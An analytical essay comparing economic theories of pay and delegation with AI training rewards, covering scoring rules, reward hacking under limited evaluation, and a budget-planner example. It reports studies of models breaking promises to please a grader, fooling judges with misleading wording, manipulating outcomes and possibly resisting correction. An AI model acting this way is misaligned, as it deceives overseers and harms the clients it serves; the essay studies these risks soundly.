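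A proper scoring rule isn't enough if the training program changes the reward afterwards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model forecasts 0.6 in half of its attempts and 0.8 in the other half. If the event happens, the attempts at 0.8 score 0.06 above average. If it doesn't, they score 0.14 below. Their expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0, which is right because both forecasts are equally far from 0.7. But GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation, which is 0.06 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. The advantage becomes +1 or −1, with an average of 0.4, so training pushes the model towards 0.8 and eventually towards certainty. The linear rule has the same flaw, which Brier's formula avoids. Turtel and colleagues removed the division when they adapted GRPO to forecasting.

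Questions with known answers also need careful selection, because a model that has already read about an event can earn the reward by remembering the outcome. The advantage of these questions is that the model can't change past events, so it can't learn to improve its score by influencing them. A developer who kept training the model on forecasts that people were acting on would lose this protection.

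## Which conditions of human pay also hold in training

An employer offers a wage to someone who already has aims, such as earning money or leaving work early. A training program instead uses a score to change the model itself. A result about pay therefore applies directly to training if it concerns only which behaviour is rewarded most. If the result depends on what the person wants apart from the pay, it applies only if the AI system has something similar.

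Many of the main results concern only which behaviour earns the highest score, so they apply to models as well as people. An honest forecast has the best expected score under Brier's rule whether a meteorologist or a neural network makes it. A forecaster whose advice decides which forecast the client can check may still score better by steering the client towards a predictable option. Unmeasured work still adds nothing to the score. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a similar result for test environments that reward only one goal, such as capturing a hidden piece of data from a target program. Selection in these environments favours agents that always pursue that goal, whatever objectives their designers gave them, because agents are selected only for what they do.

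Such results show which way training pushes a model, but not how the trained model will behave. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same open model with five strictly proper rules, under each of which an honest forecast has the best expected score. Every version forecast better than the original, but the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies was 4.3 percentage points under the logarithmic rule and 9.5 under a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

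Training can also give a model something like an employee's desire for a bonus. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that several motives can produce the same high-scoring behaviour, so scores alone don't show whether this has happened. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this desire in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then got a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

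A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model's behaviour depend much more on what it had learned about the grader's rewards. The theory of pay applies quite literally to such a model, including the concern that it will behave differently when it predicts that nobody is grading.

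A company that rents a finished model is also closer to an employer's position, because it usually can't retrain the model. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which language models shopped online for a user. The models' earlier training could override what the user wanted.

### A budget planner under three scores

Suppose a company that makes kitchen equipment is training an AI system to write its annual budget. The system could propose three budgets:

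| Budget | Expected profit next year | Chance of a profit above $2 million | Expected profit over five years | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last year's | $2.5 million | 95% | $9 million | 6 |
| Launch a new oven | $1.5 million | 40% | $14 million | 7 |
| Cut product testing | $3.5 million | 80% | $4 million | 8 |

The company would do best to launch the oven. If it scores the planner on next year's profit, training favours the cut in testing. If it uses Brier's rule to score the planner's forecast of whether profit will exceed $2 million, training favours last year's budget, because an honest forecast for that plan has an expected penalty of 0.0475, compared with 0.24 and 0.16 for the other two. Under process pay, training again favours the cut in testing, because the planner described it as removing duplicate checks and the judge didn't know enough about testing to object.

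Each score has a different remedy. If the company scored profit over five years, the oven would rank first, but each result would take five years to arrive. The company could use a simulation instead, if it correctly predicted what happens when untested ovens reach customers. For accuracy pay, the company could score only forecasts of things the budget can't affect, such as the price of steel. Those forecasts would help the company compare budgets, but someone else would have to choose one.

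The process score is the quickest to fix. The company could make the planner list every large cut and have an engineer review the list before anyone spends money. If the engineer lowers the mark for the testing cut to 3, the oven wins, but only because the judge recognised its promise. A judge who distrusted new products might give the oven a 5, and the company would repeat last year's budget.

### Risk, effort and losses

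In the linear contract, noisy results are a reason to weaken incentives because the advisor dislikes risk. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so risk aversion, r, is zero and the best share is 1 however noisy the results are. Noise still slows learning. Suppose one way of writing budgets earns $100,000 a year more on average than another, and the profit from a single budget has a standard deviation of $2 million. The developer would need about 3,200 results from each method before the difference reached twice its standard error.

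A planner with no risk aversion also lacks a safeguard. Many fund managers avoid gambling because a crash would end their careers, but a planner scored on average profit would accept a 10% chance of bankruptcy for a slightly higher average. The developer therefore has to build the company's risk aversion into the score.

When the advisor is an AI model, the cost of effort falls mostly on the firm that supplies it. A model doesn't get tired, but computation costs money, and a provider can secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that it is useful to treat AI agents, or their providers, as maximising payment minus cost, and recommends contracts that tie payment to performance.

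*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tested linear contracts on an agent already trained to respond in its own interest. A program playing the principal tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds of maths problems and settled on one close to the share the theory predicted. This supports the theory for agents that weigh costs against pay, but it doesn't show that ordinary models weigh them.

A developer who runs the model can at least measure how much it computes, but this is a poor measure of useful effort. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison, the trained model with the highest Brier penalty, 0.173, wrote about 2,700 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The model trained on the logarithmic rule wrote about 450 and had a lower penalty, 0.165.

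Limited liability need not apply in training, since developers can make a score as negative as they like, but they often bring it back. One common scheme gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer scores the same whether the model was confident or hesitant. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this reward will make models overconfident. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that adding a Brier score to a reward for correctness improved both accuracy and calibration.

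A cap on losses can also make a proper rule reward exaggeration. If a developer uses the logarithmic rule but caps the loss at 2, a forecaster who believes 0.9 expects to lose 0.29 by reporting honestly and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by limiting the forecast instead of the loss. They treated anything below 0.001 as 0.001 and anything above 0.999 as 0.999, which caps the loss at about 6.9 without rewarding exaggeration.

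A score can't recover a real loss, however. If a budget bankrupts the company, a low score only makes similar budgets less likely in future. Fear of dismissal or prison may stop an employee from proposing such a budget, but Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how such penalties would deter them.

### Refusing, reputation and acting on the result

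A human expert can turn down a contract, so the client has to make it worth accepting. A developer doesn't need the model's agreement to train it, so the developer can use zero-sum scores without adding the fixed fee that human experts would require.

A model can still decline a question by failing to give a usable answer. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tried a scheme that gave a missing forecast a Brier penalty of 0.25. An honest forecast never has a higher expected penalty than that, so the model can't gain by not answering. If the penalty were 0.1, a missing forecast would have a lower expected penalty than an honest one whenever the model put the chance of the event between about 11% and 89%. The paper's stricter scheme used a penalty of 1, the same as for the worst possible forecast.

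Concern for reputation restrains human advisors, but it also leads economists to follow the consensus or seek attention. A model has no career, so both effects disappear unless training has taught it to seek approval. Its provider does have a reputation to protect, which should discourage faults that customers can notice, but perhaps not a cut in product testing that causes trouble years later.

A model trained on past events can't influence the result after giving its advice, but a system that both writes the budget and carries it out can, and it may have more opportunity to do so than a human adviser. For example, a planner with access to the company's accounts and email could manipulate the outcome by delaying a supplier's bill until January to reach its profit target. A human consultant would usually need an employee's help to do this.

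### What a developer can do and an employer cannot

Turtel and colleagues in effect asked their model the same question eight times and erased its memory after each answer, which an employer can't do with an analyst. All eight answers concerned the same event, so none had the advantage of an easier question. This works less well for results pay, because a company can have a judge mark eight budgets but can carry out only one. Likewise, *Narrow Decision Models* notes that sending a message to one department reveals whether that department was the right one, but not which other one would have been.

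Copies of a model are also an obvious choice of opponents for joint scoring, but they are likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

According to Kolt, AI agents may be easier to observe than people, partly because developers can read a model's written reasoning, keep full records of its actions and run experiments that would be impossible with employees. Højmark and colleagues' experiment is one example, since no employer could give two copies of an employee opposite beliefs about the bonus scheme. But written reasoning is incomplete evidence. In their tests of o3, 30% to 32% of transcripts contained reasoning about the grader, while 39% to 42% ended in an action aimed at satisfying it.

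A developer can also withhold results altogether. A human judge may hear how the company's year went before marking the budget, and the advisor will probably hear too. In training, the judge can mark the plan before any result exists, and MONA prevents later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. This removes outcome bias, but the developer gives up the chance to learn from the result.

### More search and a weaker judge

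Training is much better than a human advisor at finding flaws in a score. Suppose one budget in 1,000 contains wording that fools the judge. An employee who submits 12 budgets has about a 1% chance of writing such a budget. With Turtel and colleagues' settings of 200 rounds, 32 questions a round and eight answers to each question, a model would make 51,200 attempts and produce the wording about 50 times, and each time training would make that wording more common. The same search finds better budgets, so it becomes harmful when fooling the judge raises the score more than real improvements do.

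The judge may also know less than the advisor, as the client of an expert usually does. Kolt quotes three legal scholars on the problem of asking people to monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance". Other AI systems could monitor them fast enough, but they can fail in the same ways.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of several tasks to this problem. Suppose part i of the work is worth wᵢ to the client and the evaluation gives it a weight of rᵢ. The model acts as if its weight were

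λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

if the evaluation covers that part, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't. Here λ is the degree to which the evaluation, and not the client's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that a model with limited resources never puts more than the ideal effort into parts that the evaluation misses, and normally puts in less. For AI systems, unlike most employees, a developer can estimate these weights in advance by examining the reward model.

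They call the problem structural, but it isn't necessarily large. Suppose a budget planner divides its effort between getting the figures right, which the judge checks, and finding legal problems, which the judge doesn't check. The two tasks matter equally, and the quality of each rises with the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is 0.5 and the judge's weight on the figures is correct, the planner spends 80% of its effort on the figures and the company loses about 5% of the best possible value. If λ is 0.1, the planner spends 55% on the figures and the company loses 0.1%.

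Wang and Huang expect the gap to grow as agents use more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If a fifth of pairs do, there are 19 things to check with ten tools, counting both the tools and the interacting pairs, and 1,090 with 100 tools. A developer who can run two checks per tool could cover everything with ten tools but only 18% with 100. Wang and Huang also argue that one overall score can't cover everything because a single number carries too little information. This seems too strong, since a company's long-run profit is a single number and reflects every part of the budget. The difficulty is finding an evaluator who notices all the problems before they reduce profit. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into making their work harder to evaluate.

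### The argument over agency theory

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has warned that AI systems will become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, at the expense of what people want. For example, advisors might manipulate investors into believing that their money has done some good. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objects that nothing he knows of in the large literature on principals and agents predicts such a disaster. Researchers in that field have found that hidden information, noise and collusion between agents make delegation harder, but have not found that cleverer agents do. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the losses in those models are still only modest.

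Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune. It is far from obvious that more capable managers would leave the child worse off. Hanson thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to explain why.

The best reply is that these models exclude the danger by assumption. Usually, the principal knows every action the agent could take, and courts enforce the contract. A much cleverer agent is dangerous mainly because it may think of an action the principal hasn't considered. Very few models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse a result. The models also measure how much an agent gains from the relationship, but not what it does with the gains. If AI systems did most of the world's work, even ordinary gains could add up to a great deal of power.

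Hanson's defenders can answer that human clients don't have complete lists either. The Art Institute of Chicago survived its losses in a hedge fund it didn't understand, and the high fees that hedge fund clients pay are far from a catastrophe. These cases support Hanson's view that failures of delegation are usually limited. They are weaker evidence about agents that no one else can check, because the child in his example can turn to courts, rival managers and relatives who understand money.

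Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, consider this outside support essential. They compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation. Designers can't foresee everything, and some of what they value is too hard to specify. In their main example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person with the same contract would walk round it, because law and custom supply the missing term, with penalties for ignoring it.

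They draw two practical lessons from economics. First, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's work, a designer may need to weaken the reward for a self-driving car's speed if courtesy to other drivers is hard to measure. Second, a designer might reward a system for wider results, which resembles selling the business to the agent. For example, a program that labels photographs for a social network could be rewarded partly for the network's advertising revenue and for avoiding bad publicity. The two lessons can conflict, because wider results are noisier and give the system more things to influence.

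Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also acknowledge an important difference from employment, which is that a designer chooses the AI system's goal, so in principle the designer and the system have no conflict. A conflict arises when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, and a sufficiently strategic system might then resist correction. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) turns the comparison with employment into an optimisation problem in which the language model is the agent and the reward is its contract.

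Language models are trained on a great deal of text about law and custom, so a modern system could probably identify the missing term, which is to avoid the vase. But a system that can identify the term may still not follow it. The late version of o3 sometimes broke a promise while acknowledging in its reasoning that it was doing so.

Legal scholars disagree about how much to borrow from the rules for human agents. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and penalties all transfer poorly to AI agents, and that giving these agents a financial stake of their own would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. He also thinks harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence rather than disloyalty. That explanation fits a customer-service system that gets a company's policy wrong, but not one that knowingly breaks a promise because doing so pleases its grader.

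*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) agrees that courts shouldn't simply apply agency law to AI agents, but uses that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. A company could turn such a list into questions for the judge of its budget planner, such as whether the planner stayed within its authority and whether it disclosed everything the directors would want to know. A budget that described a cut in product testing as the removal of duplicate checks would fail the second question, if the judge knew what the checks were for.
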